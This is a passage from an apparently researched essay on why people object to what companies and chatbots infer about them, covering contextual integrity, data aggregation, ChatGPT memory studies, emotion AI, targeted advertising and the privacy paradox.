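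Monteiro and colleagues found several cases in which ChatGPT's inferences didn't match a participant's purpose. One participant had used it to brainstorm ideas for a course on acting for business, and it inferred an interest in acting. It also treated class assignments as lasting research interests. Most participants said in some form that their comfort depended on whether the system used the content for the reason they had entered it. The researchers conclude that a prompt is a request tied to a situation, but the inferences drawn from it are meant to hold in every situation.

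One participant sketched this distinction as three zones. Personal life and rants were private. The platform could see everyday tasks but not use them to personalise its answers, while it could use professional goals and interests for personalisation. The participant sorted information by the part of their life it came from, without rating how sensitive each fact was.

The theory also explains why people can accept an inference but object to where it goes. In Yun and colleagues' study, 18 of the 20 participants agreed that the map of their topics was accurate, and several found it useful for understanding themselves. But 17 worried about companies using the same technology to build profiles of people's values. *Through Their Eyes* (2025), a study of what AI models can infer from social media videos, reports that in earlier research, people who had seen what systems inferred about them also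 tended to reject third-party use of the sensitive inferences.

It is less clear that contextual integrity explains why people mind inferred data more than provided data. Provided data can end up in the wrong setting just as easily. If a chatbot company sold the text of Nadia's lease question to a letting agent, it would break the same expectation without inferring anything. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, Facebook used the stated and the inferred gender for the same purpose, so neither the recipient nor the purpose can explain the gap.

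A defender of the theory can answer that users expect Facebook to use what they put on their profiles but not what it guesses about them. That may be true, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because researchers can describe almost any objection as a response to a broken norm if they name the norm after hearing the objection. To test the explanation, they would have to state beforehand which norms apply to inferences, then check whether people object when those norms are broken.

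### Where the explanations disagree

The table shows how well each of the five explanations predicts findings that distinguish between them. "Yes" means the explanation would predict the finding without the others, and "partly" means it would need an extra assumption.

| Finding | Ownership | Not choosing to tell | Surprise | Being described | Wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People mind an inferred gender more than a stated one | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
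| ChatGPT users dislike most wrong inferences | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Facebook users laugh at wrong ad categories | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| People are uneasy about some inferences they expected | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| People trust the platform more than advertisers | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

People's lack of choice about sharing a fact is the only explanation that predicts the gap between inferred and stated facts without further assumptions. Surprise could explain the gap if people didn't expect Facebook to infer their gender, and a dislike of being described could explain it if they expected Facebook to get their gender wrong. Both assumptions are plausible, but Kim and colleagues did not test either.

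The fact that people didn't choose to tell can't explain their reaction to wrong inferences, though. If Nadia isn't separating, she has no separation to keep private. It also can't explain why people would rather the platform had an inference than an advertiser, since they didn't choose to tell either of them. Contextual integrity better explains why people care who has the inference, and the idea that people mind being misdescribed better explains their reaction to errors.

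The explanations probably apply to different parts of the same experience. Nadia might be startled when the chatbot mentions her separation, resent that she didn't get to raise it herself, and then worry about who else will find out. If she isn't separating, she might just be annoyed. A single comfort rating in a survey would combine reactions that have different causes and call for different remedies. Explaining how the chatbot knew could reduce her surprise, for example, but wouldn't give her back the choice of when to tell people.

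### Which explanations have direct evidence?

The most direct evidence specifically about inferences concerns surprise, which predicted discomfort separately from intrusiveness in Monteiro and colleagues' study. But people gave all their ratings in one sitting, and the researchers didn't vary how surprising the inferences were, so people who already disliked an inference may have been more likely to call it surprising.

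There is strong evidence for contextual integrity's claim that recipients matter. When Martin and Nissenbaum varied who collected the data, the ratings changed. People were also warier of third parties in both Zhang and colleagues' survey and Monteiro and colleagues' study. The evidence that people object when a system uses their words for a different purpose comes mainly from interviews with the 18 ChatGPT users, because the questionnaire paired each recipient with a single purpose.

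Ratings show that people tend to be less comfortable with inaccurate inferences. The further claim that people object to a system defining who they are rests on philosophical arguments and interview comments.

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that it matters how a company learned a fact, but doesn't explain why. One interpretation is that an inference takes away people's chance to tell or withhold the fact. Register and colleagues' philosophical argument and Monteiro and colleagues' reading of their interviews support this. Researchers could test it by asking some people to approve an accurate inference before a system uses it and showing others the same inference after the system has used it. If the choice matters, the first group should be more comfortable.

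The ownership explanation has the least direct support. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said that inferences about their routines were personal and that other people shouldn't know them, but "owner" and "co-owner" are the researchers' terms. Their survey measured perceived risk, not whether people felt that a conclusion belonged to them. The survey's higher risk ratings for third parties fit contextual integrity just as well.

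## Why do people object to profiles and to the linking of their data?

Nadia's chatbot worked from only three questions. A company that also had her calendar, contacts and location could conclude much more, because each source helps it interpret the others. People object to linking data this way for some of the same reasons they object to single inferences. They also object because a profile lasts, can reach companies they have never dealt with, and can change how others treat them. Some people object even when the company has inferred almost nothing and has only used facts they provided in a way they didn't expect.

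### How harmless items add up

Suppose an app can read Ruth's phone. Her calendar shows a blood test every third Friday, one of her contacts works at the city hospital, and her phone is often near that hospital on Monday mornings. Each fact has an ordinary explanation, since many people have regular blood tests, know a nurse or use a gym near a hospital. Together, they suggest that Ruth is having regular hospital treatment, perhaps for cancer.

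In an invented example, 100 of the app's 10,000 users are having regular treatment at the hospital. Half of these patients have the blood tests in their calendar, half have a contact at the hospital, and 80% are often nearby on Mondays. Among the other 9,900 users, the proportions are 5%, 10% and 10%.

| What the app finds | Patients who match | Other people who match | Chance that a match is a patient |
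|---|---|---|---|
| Regular blood tests | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| A contact at the hospital | 50 | 990 | 5% |
| Often nearby on Mondays | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| All three | 20 | 5 | 80% |

No single item raises the chance above one in ten, but the three together raise it to four in five. The last row assumes that the items are unrelated among people who aren't patients. A hospital porter, though, would have both the contact and the location, so the real chance would be lower. The app could also be wrong about whose illness it is, because Ruth might be driving her father to his appointments.

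An app can also link a person's data with information about other people. In the study by Radway and colleagues, one participant's phone supplied only their location, and a model combined it with information it already had about the neighbourhood. It inferred from the neighbourhood's voting history that the participant was probably a Democrat, and it took the area's reputation for diversity as evidence that they might be involved in the LGBTQ+ community.

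The study probably understates what linkage can reveal, because the models analysed photos, calendars, contacts and locations separately, and only the final stage had the results from all of them.

### Solove's idea of aggregation

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this problem aggregation. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2005) divides privacy problems into collecting information about people, processing it, spreading it, and intruding on their lives, and classes aggregation as a problem of processing. A summary of the same title by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, quotes his explanation that one piece of information "is not very telling", but combined pieces "begin to form a portrait of a person".

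Solove gave several reasons why aggregating data can harm people. It reveals things that no single record shows, which goes beyond what people expect others to find out. It gives whoever holds the data more power over them. The resulting profile can also mislead, because it leaves out most of a person's life and separates each fact from the circumstances that explain it.

Aggregation makes inference easier, but each can happen without the other. A company could put Ruth's three items in one file without concluding anything, and a chatbot can infer work pressure from a single email. People can therefore object to aggregation even when every fact in the file is true and already known to someone. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1989, when it ruled that the FBI did not have to release a man's criminal record sheet to journalists. Many of the entries were already in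 public records held by courts and police forces, but the Court considered the compiled sheet a greater threat to his privacy than the separate records.

Radway and colleagues describe what can happen when a company links data on a large scale. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Gravy Analytics, which had collected and sold location data without people's consent. The data covered about a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship. A year later, hackers stole terabytes of the company's location data, which had come from thousands of apps, including Candy Crush, Tinder and several pregnancy trackers. Someone playing Candy Crush would have had little reason to think about who could find out which medical offices or places of worship they visited.

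### What a chatbot's profile contains

A chatbot can build a profile from one source because people discuss so many parts of their lives with it. Dash and colleagues analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from a group of 80 users, mostly in the United States and Europe. The 65 users who had any entries averaged about 32 each. ChatGPT saved 96% of the entries without a detectable request.

The researchers used GPT-4o to check each entry for personal data as defined in EU law, for the law's special categories, and for psychological information.

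| What the memories contained | Share of entries | Share of people with at least one such entry |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

The table shows the effect of aggregation. Any one entry was unlikely to contain special-category data, but more than half the people had at least one entry that did. Health data was the most common kind, and 35% of the people had some in their memories. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information such as health details unless the user asks.

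These figures are approximate. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time on average. The 28% figure also seems low, since EU law counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which would cover almost anything ChatGPT stores about an account holder. GPT-4o seems to have looked mainly for details such as names, jobs and social identity.

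Most of the psychological entries recorded what people wanted, such as a wish to make meaningful changes in life, and only 14% recorded emotions. Some entries combined facts about different parts of a person's life, such as one recording that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had limited access to doctors and were short of money.

Most of this information came from what users had typed. GPT-4o, asked to judge whether each entry followed from the conversations, rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. These ratings are a better measure than the 84% that Dash and colleagues give for direct grounding, which appears to be the average share of an entry's words that also appeared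 somewhere in the user's history. Common words would match by chance, so the 84% is weak evidence that an entry is faithful.

The analysis measures what profiles contain, not what people think of them. But it shows that someone who objects to a ChatGPT profile is often objecting to a collection of things they said, and only sometimes to a conclusion they never stated.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar pattern in 7,051 memory entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had saved about 95% of them without a detectable request. The researchers were most concerned about health questions that people had probably thought of as temporary. For example, ChatGPT had turned someone's question about a cough and a fever into a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Another entry combined a person's age, work on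 a family farm, severe depression and treatment at a local rehabilitation programme. A neighbour who saw that entry could probably work out who it was about. (The researchers changed identifying details in their published examples.)

However, their figures don't show that ChatGPT picks out the riskiest information to save. The model they used for the analysis rated 3.63% of memory entries and 3.62% of conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk. Stigmatised conditions made up about 5% of the health information in memories, compared with 8% in conversations. The greater risk from memories probably comes from convenience. A stranger could read a short list of them far faster than all of a user's conversations, and half the users in the full dataset had at least 75.

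Both studies examined an older version of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system that builds a profile in the background from many conversations. OpenAI began introducing it in June 2026. It also updates what it has stored, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. This should reduce the outdated entries that users complained about in earlier research. But the system also makes linking conversations the normal way ChatGPT remembers. Users can read and correct a summary of their profile, which OpenAI describes as showing the highlights.

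### Ads made from facts people had provided

Hanson, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Data Out of Context to Hyper-Personalize Ads*, tested how people react when an unknown company seems to have linked their personal details. Participants first completed a short survey that included questions about films and shops and asked for their first name, their partner's first name and the kind of restaurant they might like to visit. The researchers estimated each person's town from their internet connection.

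More than a week later, 280 people online and 25 in person took a second survey. At the start, they received a text message or saw a banner ad for SUPEReats, a fictional restaurant booking service. About half got a version that included their name, their partner's name (or the fact that they were single), their preferred cuisine and their town. The others got a generic ad.

The researchers then asked people for their first reaction, and analysed the answers of those who had seen the ad and hadn't suspected it was part of the study. Just under half of the 86 online participants who got the personalised version described feeling scared, shocked, creeped out or uncomfortable, while nobody who got the generic version did. One participant was alarmed, "wondering how it knew my spouse's name and my location". Some participants blamed Google, Yelp or Facebook, and only one guessed the details had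 come from a survey.

Participants had typed in almost everything in the ad themselves, and only their town was inferred. When the researchers asked how comfortable they would be with ads that used each detail, 81% were uncomfortable with their partner's name, 57% with their relationship status and 55% with their own first name. They were more comfortable with the inferred town and their favourite cuisine. Some explained that these details were vague enough to apply to many people, while others thought an advertiser couldn't easily find out a partner's name.

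So provided data can disturb people more than inferred data if it appears in the wrong context. Solove calls this kind of problem secondary use, where someone collects information for one purpose and uses it for another without consent. But participants didn't know where the advertiser got its information, and some may have imagined spying or a leak, so the experiment can't separate their dislike of the linkage from their uncertainty about how it happened.

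The reaction also didn't significantly change how much people disclosed next. After the ad, the researchers asked 43 increasingly personal questions about subjects such as money, illness and pornography, each with a clear "prefer not to say" option. Participants answered 37 on average, whether or not the ad was personalised. Many said they trusted the recruitment site, so the ad may not have given them a reason to distrust the survey.

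### How the topic changes people's comfort with profiling

People's comfort with profiling also depends on what a company concludes from the profile. In *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising* (2024), Sarita Schoenebeck, Cami Goray, Amulya Vadapalli and Nazanin Andalibi asked more than 1,000 US adults how comfortable they were with ads on 28 topics, including bicycles, gambling websites, sexual enhancement products and treatment for eating disorders. Comfort varied gradually across the topics, and the researchers concluded that no list could divide topics into sensitive and not sensitive for everyone.

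They also compared targeted ads with contextual ads, which depend on the page someone is reading and don't need a profile. For example, an ad for running shoes might appear beside an article about marathons. People were more comfortable with contextual ads on average, which suggests that they object to profiling itself. For some of the most sensitive topics, though, they were no more comfortable with contextual ads than with targeted ones.

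Perhaps people don't want to see an ad for eating disorder treatment, whatever the reason they're shown it. They may also doubt that the ad is unrelated to them, since someone who has struggled with food could take it personally. In either case, a company that stopped using profiles would remove only some of the discomfort. Participants were also consistently uncomfortable with targeted ads in places such as shops, gyms and bathrooms, perhaps because other people might see the ad and draw conclusions about the person it targets.

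The researchers argue that people with health, money or relationship problems may need the most protection, which an average comfort rating can hide. For example, most people might not mind an ad for a gambling site, but someone trying to stop gambling could find it very harmful.

### Moods, stress and mental health

A profile can include how someone feels as well as what they do. Emotion AI is software that claims to infer feelings from people's faces, voices, writing or wearable devices. Health care providers can use it to look for signs of mental illness. According to *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (UMSI News, University of Michigan School of Information, 2024), more than half of large US employers use it to monitor staff by inferring their internal states.

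Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, asked two groups of US adults to judge uses of emotion inference. One group of 300 was representative of the population by sex, age and race. The other, of 385, consisted of people of colour, people with mental illness and people of minority genders. Each person judged 56 scenarios, which combined two settings (work and health care), two kinds of data (images or video, and speech or text) and 14 purposes, such as diagnosis or preventing harm.

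People's judgements were generally unfavourable, although the scenarios were fairly reassuring. All the purposes were supposed to benefit the worker or patient, and every scenario assumed consent and confidentiality. People would presumably have judged an employer who secretly used the software to choose whom to dismiss much more harshly.

People's views depended heavily on the purpose. At work, they were more positive about using inferred emotions to improve safety, provide mental health support for groups, or improve an organisation's mental health resources, and more negative about employers using them for medical diagnosis. Even in health care, people judged all but one of the purposes more negatively. The researchers' explanation, as in the example of the mind-reading doctor, is that automatic inference bypasses the patient's decision about what to tell.

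Judgments of the scenarios also varied with people's trust in employers and health care providers, and with how sensitive they considered emotional information. Participants in the minority sample were more concerned about privacy than those in the general sample, but more positive about purposes that could improve their support or access to care. Someone who has had trouble getting treatment may want software to notice that she is depressed and still fear what a hospital or employer would do with the information.

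In a later, broader survey, Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber asked nearly 600 people in the United States about emotion AI in 11 contexts, including job interviews, border control, cars and children's toys. UMSI News' *Feeling unheard* (2025) reports that comfort was low in all of them, even health care, which was rated highest. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise.

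The report describes minorities and people with disabilities as less comfortable, but also states that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in contexts such as public spaces and job interviews. The results for "marginalised groups" as a whole may therefore not apply to each group.

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, explain why workers may find these inferences especially intrusive. Many jobs require people to display emotions they don't feel. A receptionist, for example, may have to smile at customers after receiving bad news. The software could help her employer enforce the smile or reveal the sadness she was trying to hide. Either way, she would have less control over which feelings she keeps to herself.

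None of these studies compared an inferred emotion with the same emotion disclosed by the person. A worker might be just as reluctant to tell her manager that she is depressed as to let software infer it.

### What people fear a profile will be used for

Asked why they dislike profiles, some people name a specific consequence, while others only find the profile creepy or too accurate. At the end of the smartphone study, only 9% of participants mentioned later problems such as surveillance, data breaches or sharing with third parties. They did so in optional written answers to a question about future behaviour, so the figure probably understates how many were worried.

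One reason people object to profiles is that companies can use them to sell things. Participants in the restaurant experiment objected to giving up so much personal information for such a trivial purpose, and one called details about their social relationships "pretty fascist information to have" for selling things. Monteiro and colleagues found that ChatGPT users were much less comfortable with advertisers than with the platform. Home assistant users saw more risk in third parties than in the provider.

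People also fear that a profile will lead others to judge them, rightly or wrongly. Workers fear that emotion AI will misunderstand them as well as watch them, and those in the 2023 study listed damage to their reputation and relationships among the harms. In *Representation, Self-Determination, and Refusal*, 18 LGBTQ+ people described the ads they saw as stereotypical and tokenising. They wanted better ads but also distrusted the idea of a system categorising them at all. More accurate profiling would give them better ads but would still categorise them.

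The fear of misjudgement is reasonable, because commercial profiles can be very inaccurate. Radway and colleagues cite research in which major data brokers correctly identified people's gender and age group only 24% of the time on average. Companies can profit from targeted ads even when the profiles are wrong about many of the people who see them, but a mistake does more harm when someone uses the profile to make a decision about a person. Buyers of such data have used it to decide who is eligible for public benefits.

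Discrimination is a related worry, and people may object to group targeting even when it brings them a relevant product. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of a Band-Aid advertising campaign on a scale from 1 to 9. The rating was 6.99 for a campaign aimed at a general audience, and 6.24 when participants read that the campaign targeted only Black consumers with designs the advertiser thought they would like.

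Finally, people worry about who might see the information. One phone owner, whose job put confidential client information on their phone, was upset that AI could draw on personal and work data together. Linking the data made the problem worse by removing the separation between the two. Others, including a participant who knew people in recovery from addiction, feared exposing relatives or friends. The Target case, in which coupons revealed a teenager's pregnancy to her family, shows that a company can expose someone at home without sharing the data.

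A profile makes each of these consequences more likely because it keeps and combines information that people would otherwise forget or never put together. People therefore have a reason to object to a profile regardless of how the company learned any single fact in it. The law limits some of these uses, but people often can't tell whether a company has used a profile about them.

### What people gain from personalisation

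Companies link data partly because it can make their products more useful. OpenAI gives the example of a user asking what to buy for an underwater photography setup. ChatGPT produces a general checklist without memory, but with memory it looks up products for the user's exact camera and flashes. Someone who has already explained her equipment would probably be glad not to do it again.

Another of OpenAI's examples involves more personal information. A user asks for help planning a few days in Singapore after a work trip, and ChatGPT suggests wildlife parks because the user likes photographing animals. It recommends restaurants with proper tables because the user dislikes cramped seating when eating alone, and it describes the user's need for air conditioning at night as "unusually strict". These details improve the plan, but a person who asked for travel ideas might not expect the answer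 to mention how they sleep and whether they eat alone.

OpenAI chose these examples to promote the feature, so they show what memory can do but not how many users value it. The research offers some independent support. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were more comfortable with the platform using an inference if they found it useful. In the smartphone study, some of the people who didn't plan to change their behaviour said the inferences weren't sensitive, accurate or identifying enough to bother them. Another 5% of participants said they generally weren't concerned about data privacy, and about 1% felt they had nothing to hide.

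A clear reason for using personal information can also change how people judge its use. In a second version of the Band-Aid campaign, the advertiser explained that it had designed bandages in darker colours to match Black consumers' skin tones. Participants rated this version 7.20 for fairness, about the same as the general campaign (7.17). The advertiser was still targeting people by race, but those people could see how they would benefit. A similar explanation might not work for a profile that combines hundreds of facts, because a company may not know in advance how it will use them.

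## If people mind inferences, why do they share the data behind them?

Many people who object to inferences share the data behind them every day. Most of the ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study, for example, were uncomfortable with at least one inference but used a chatbot every day. This gap is called the privacy paradox, and one could conclude from it that people don't really mind the inferences.

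Sharing data shows that people don't mind the inferences drawn from it only if they knew what could be inferred and felt free to refuse. They may not have foreseen the inference, they may have foreseen it and decided that the product was worth it, or they may have wanted to refuse and thought they couldn't. These explanations predict different behaviour. Someone who didn't foresee an inference should share less once she learns about it, while someone who thought the product was worth it should carry on. Someone who felt unable to refuse should do so if she gets an easy way.

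### What a thermostat seems to reveal

For *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy*, Serena Zheng and colleagues interviewed 11 people from eight US households between November 2016 and February 2017. Interviewees gave a video tour of their devices, then discussed what data the devices collected and who might see it.

They generally worried about cameras and microphones, and several saw no risk in anything else. One would rather have someone hack a smart plug than the camera in the living room. Another thought a thermostat recorded only the temperature of the house at different times, which didn't seem very private. A third realised that a company could see how cold the house was and that the door had opened 15 times, but wasn't bothered. Yet a company could use those readings to work out when the house is empty and when the people in it work and sleep.

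A lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain this well, because seven of the eight households included someone with a background in computer science or the technology industry. One woman made such inferences herself. When she was away from home, she checked her devices to feel close to her family. If the lamp by her husband's chair was on, she assumed he was reading, and if the kitchen was unusually warm, she thought they might be cooking dinner. The manufacturer could draw the same conclusions from the same readings. Perhaps people notice more easily what their data reveals when they are the ones interpreting it.

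This is a small group of early adopters, and people have since had years of news about smart devices. By 2020, participants in Forstmann and colleagues' survey mostly agreed that someone could infer a great deal from simple measurements. But their average concern about having the sensors was only 3.48 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint of 4. Of the 13 sensors, only fingerprint readers scored clearly above the midpoint. People can apparently accept that data reveals a lot in general without picturing what their own thermostat data reveals.

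### Testing what people can foresee

It may be harder for people to foresee what a voice recording reveals, because software can infer where they come from, their personality or their state of health from how they speak. Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022), in *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 683 people in the UK and found little awareness of this in any group, including people who had worked in computer science. According to ZME Science's *Smart voices*, only 18.7% were even "somewhat aware" that a recording could reveal something about a person's physical or mental health, and about 42.5% had not thought it possible.

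People may overstate their awareness of an inference once a researcher describes it, since it can seem obvious in hindsight. Wang and Feamster avoided this problem by asking 240 people to predict what a language model could infer from short, computer-generated texts in the style of online comments. A model could infer one of eight attributes from each of the 32 texts: age, birthplace, location, education, income, occupation, relationship status or sex. Each participant read four texts and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute.

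Participants spotted the right attribute 48% of the time. Someone choosing ratings at random would have spotted it 40% of the time, because two of the five options counted as a yes. Only 8% of participants got all four texts right, and 14% got none. Participants did best with location and relationship status, which more than 60% spotted, and worst with occupation, which 21% spotted. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

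The comparison with chance makes participants look slightly worse than they were. Participants also earned credit for ruling out attributes that a text didn't reveal, and their scores imply that they ruled out about two-thirds of these, so they weren't simply guessing. However, the task was easier than ordinary life, where nobody tells people there is something to find.

Some of the inferences were also little more than stereotypes. In the dataset, the comment "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" counts as a sign that the writer is single. Predicting that inference requires guessing a model's assumptions about laundry, which is a different skill from noticing the obvious consequences of one's words, and perhaps a harder one.

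After revealing the attribute, the researchers asked how concerned participants would be about including the text in a conversation with a chatbot. 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four of their texts, and 28% weren't concerned about any. Wang and Feamster consider this a minimum level of concern, because the texts weren't about the participants. Even so, the 28% knew about the inference when they answered, so a lack of foresight can't explain why they weren't concerned.

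Participants then tried to rewrite each text, without changing its meaning, so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. The researchers gave the same task to ChatGPT and also ran the texts through Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal information in messages.

| Who rewrote the text | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders such as "[NAME]" | 24% |
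| Rescriber, using more general wording | 12% |

The figures for Rescriber cover only the 78% of texts in which it found any personal information. If the other texts counted as failures, its rates would be about 19% and 9%.

Participants failed to hide the attribute nearly three-quarters of the time, even though they knew which one it was. Most often, they reworded the sentence but left the clue in place. One text began "MBA felt right" and mentioned that doors had opened "career-wise". A participant hid the writer's education by changing "MBA" to "my degree", but another removed "career-wise" and kept "MBA", so the education was still visible. ChatGPT made similar mistakes. In a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz, it changed the building's name to "a famous palace" but kept the detail that an executed monarch wandered its ornate halls, and the model could still identify the city.

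### Convenience and trust

Some people know they are giving up some privacy and think the benefits are worth it. Researchers call this weighing of benefits against risks the privacy calculus. The most privacy-minded of Zheng and colleagues' interviewees had set up his own home automation system to avoid commercial devices. He still wanted to try a Nest thermostat, and admitted that "sometimes I do just go with what's convenient".

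Whether interviewees minded a company having their data also depended on what they expected in return. Ten of the 11 didn't mind manufacturers collecting it, because the company might improve the product. Six didn't mind advertisers having it. All 11 objected to their internet provider having it, since they thought the provider had nothing to offer in return. Any company with a record of someone's lights could infer the same bedtime, so these answers don't reflect how much each company could infer.

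Many interviewees didn't think they were trading privacy for convenience. They had bought well-known brands and assumed, without checking, that those companies protected their data. One assumed that the protection "is already there". Someone who believes that the manufacturer anonymises everything sees no loss of privacy to weigh against the convenience.

Chatbot users face a more direct trade-off, because the details that reveal something about them are often the ones the chatbot needs. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. One participant worked hard to keep personal information out of their prompts but found the answers "too generic". Nadia could keep the chatbot from inferring her separation only by not asking how to take a name off a lease.

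However, people can weigh only the drawbacks they know about. A homeowner can see the lights dim at eleven every night, but she may never find out that an insurer has used the same data to estimate how well she sleeps. So even when people seem to have weighed the trade-off, they may also have failed to foresee how their data would be used.

### Why so few people opt out

Only 15 of Malki and colleagues' 211 participants, or 7%, had ever opted out of having their conversations used to train AI models. This looks like a striking gap between attitudes and behaviour, but much of it has a simpler explanation. About 71% hadn't known that they could opt out. Of the 61 people who had known, at least 46 still hadn't done so. (The paper gives this figure as 41, which would be impossible if only 15 people had opted out.)

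Most participants also had little objection to training. The researchers described ten things that could happen to someone's chats and asked participants whether they had heard of each one, whether they thought it was possible, and how concerned they were. The table shows three of the ten.

| What happens to the chats | Had heard of it | Thought it possible | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
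| The company trains its models on them | 76% | 99% | 9% |
| Advertisers buy insights about a user's health and target them with remedies | 39% | 92% | 52% |
| Credit agencies buy predictions of a user's finances, which affects their credit score | 20% | 80% | 59% |

So most of the people who left the training setting alone were acting in line with their views. They worried much more about companies drawing conclusions from their chats, though few had thought about this in the case of credit scores before the survey. Some of that worry was probably about the outcome, since anyone would dislike a lower credit score however it came about. Opting out of training would not prevent either outcome, because the setting controls only whether the company trains models on the chats and doesn't stop anyone from analysing them for another purpose.

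Other answers fit the idea that people feel unable to prevent inferences. When the researchers asked about the challenges of protecting their privacy, 14 of the 151 people who gave usable written answers expressed cynicism about technology companies or thought privacy was a lost cause. One shared freely because their data was already "all over the Internet". Another said avoiding chatbots wouldn't help, because "you're still hoovered up as a data point". The share is small, but the researchers hadn't asked directly about resignation. The same distrust led others to share less.

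Some people also believed they had more control than they did. More than a third (36%) thought that opting out would remove what a model had already learned from their chats, which it doesn't. People who limited what they told chatbots mostly left out names and other details or made them vaguer, and most were confident that this was enough. Only seven mentioned inferences or profiles. One of the few who saw the problem said that people might give information away through simple prompts and "not even realize" it.

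### What students did when a warning appeared

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) instead watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT. The students summarised emails, searched contracts and drafted messages while thinking aloud. The documents contained social security numbers, addresses and dates of birth, which the researchers asked the students to treat as real. The researchers told them only afterwards that the study was about privacy.

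In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about whether to protect any of this information. One left out some details at first but later stopped doing so, and another barely used the chatbot. Nobody looked for the settings that turn off memory and model training, although these were in the same place as in the real ChatGPT.

In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing names, contact details, social security numbers or dates of birth. It offered to remove each item, replace it with a fake, or in some cases make it more general. Of the nine students who tried to send such details, three anonymised everything the panel flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. Five students also used at least one of the two privacy settings, which the panel now showed them.

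In the first session, the students were concentrating on the task. Their behaviour doesn't fit the idea that they had weighed the risks or given up on privacy. Once protecting the data took only a click, most of them did it. One said they wouldn't normally anonymise anything, but the panel made it easier.

When students did think about privacy, they usually considered what the chatbot needed. They kept names that would make a summary clearer and removed dates of birth that had nothing to do with the question. Most left the chatbot's memory on because it improved the answers and saved them from repeating instructions. Only two turned it off, and neither seemed sure what effect that would have.

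The panel protected only identifying details, however. Four students noticed or suspected that it hadn't flagged other sensitive information, such as a bank account number, but did nothing to protect it. One thought that sharing an insurance document would be fine as long as the name wasn't in it. Removing a name can protect someone from a stranger who sees the document later, but it does much less to prevent inferences by the chatbot company, which already knows whose account the document came from.

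Ten students from one field can't show how most people behave, and none of the data was theirs. The panel always came in the second session, so some of the change may have come from practice or from students guessing what the study was about. Still, the difference between the sessions is large enough to suggest that people often share data because nothing prompts them to think about it.

### Judging data by what it says

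People who do think about privacy tend to protect information that could hurt them on its own. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), asked 267 US chatbot users what information they would hesitate to share with one. Nearly all chose credit card numbers (94.8%) and social security numbers (91.4%). But 59.4% wouldn't hesitate to share any of 12 personal preferences, such as their favourite restaurant, brand, city or family member.

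A thief can do harm with a card number right away, while a favourite restaurant seems harmless, but together with a brand and a city it could suggest where someone lives and how much they earn. The participants were young and highly educated, and the researchers recruited them through social media and friends, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people.

Malki and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single topic, personal finance. In their study, 51% of participants weren't willing to share their credit score with a chatbot at all, but only 28% refused to share their monthly budget and purchases. A company could use the budget to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, which is roughly what a credit score measures. Some participants may have been more willing to share a budget because a chatbot can do more with it, although the researchers had told them to assume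 that every kind of information was relevant to their task.

So people may worry little about the data they provide only because they haven't seen what can be inferred from it, as the recommender experiments also suggested. Someone who rates her budget as not very sensitive is probably rating a list of bills, not the financial trouble a company could infer from them.

Low concern doesn't always come from a failure to think ahead, though. More than a quarter of Wang and Feamster's participants remained unconcerned after learning what their texts revealed.

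### What happens when people find out

If people share data because they don't foresee the inferences, learning about those inferences should change what they do. *I'm not for sale* (2025) provides tentative evidence that it does. Young people explored a tool that displayed location records and what someone could learn from them, and 56% said the number of possible inferences surprised them. When asked about privacy tools, 76.3% said they would be willing to use them. The researchers argue that seeing the inferences encouraged people to protect themselves, but the numbering of the survey questions suggests that participants answered the one about privacy tools before the demonstration. If so, the demonstration can't explain their willingness.

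Kröger and colleagues showed participants a short video about what voice analysis can reveal. ZME Science reports that participants were only moderately concerned afterwards, but most became less inclined to use voice-controlled devices. The phone owners who saw inferences from their own data also became less willing to share it.

People who learn where their data goes seem to react less. Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, began with 152 people who had installed IoT Inspector, a program that lists the companies and countries each device in a home contacts. Of these, 35 finished the study.

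Before seeing the report, 15 of the 35 disagreed that their devices kept their best interests in mind when handling personal data, and 11 agreed. Afterwards, 28 said that most of their expectations had proved right. Only 20 people had been trusting or neutral, so at least eight of the 28 must have started out distrustful. For them, the report presumably confirmed that their devices were as bad as they had thought.

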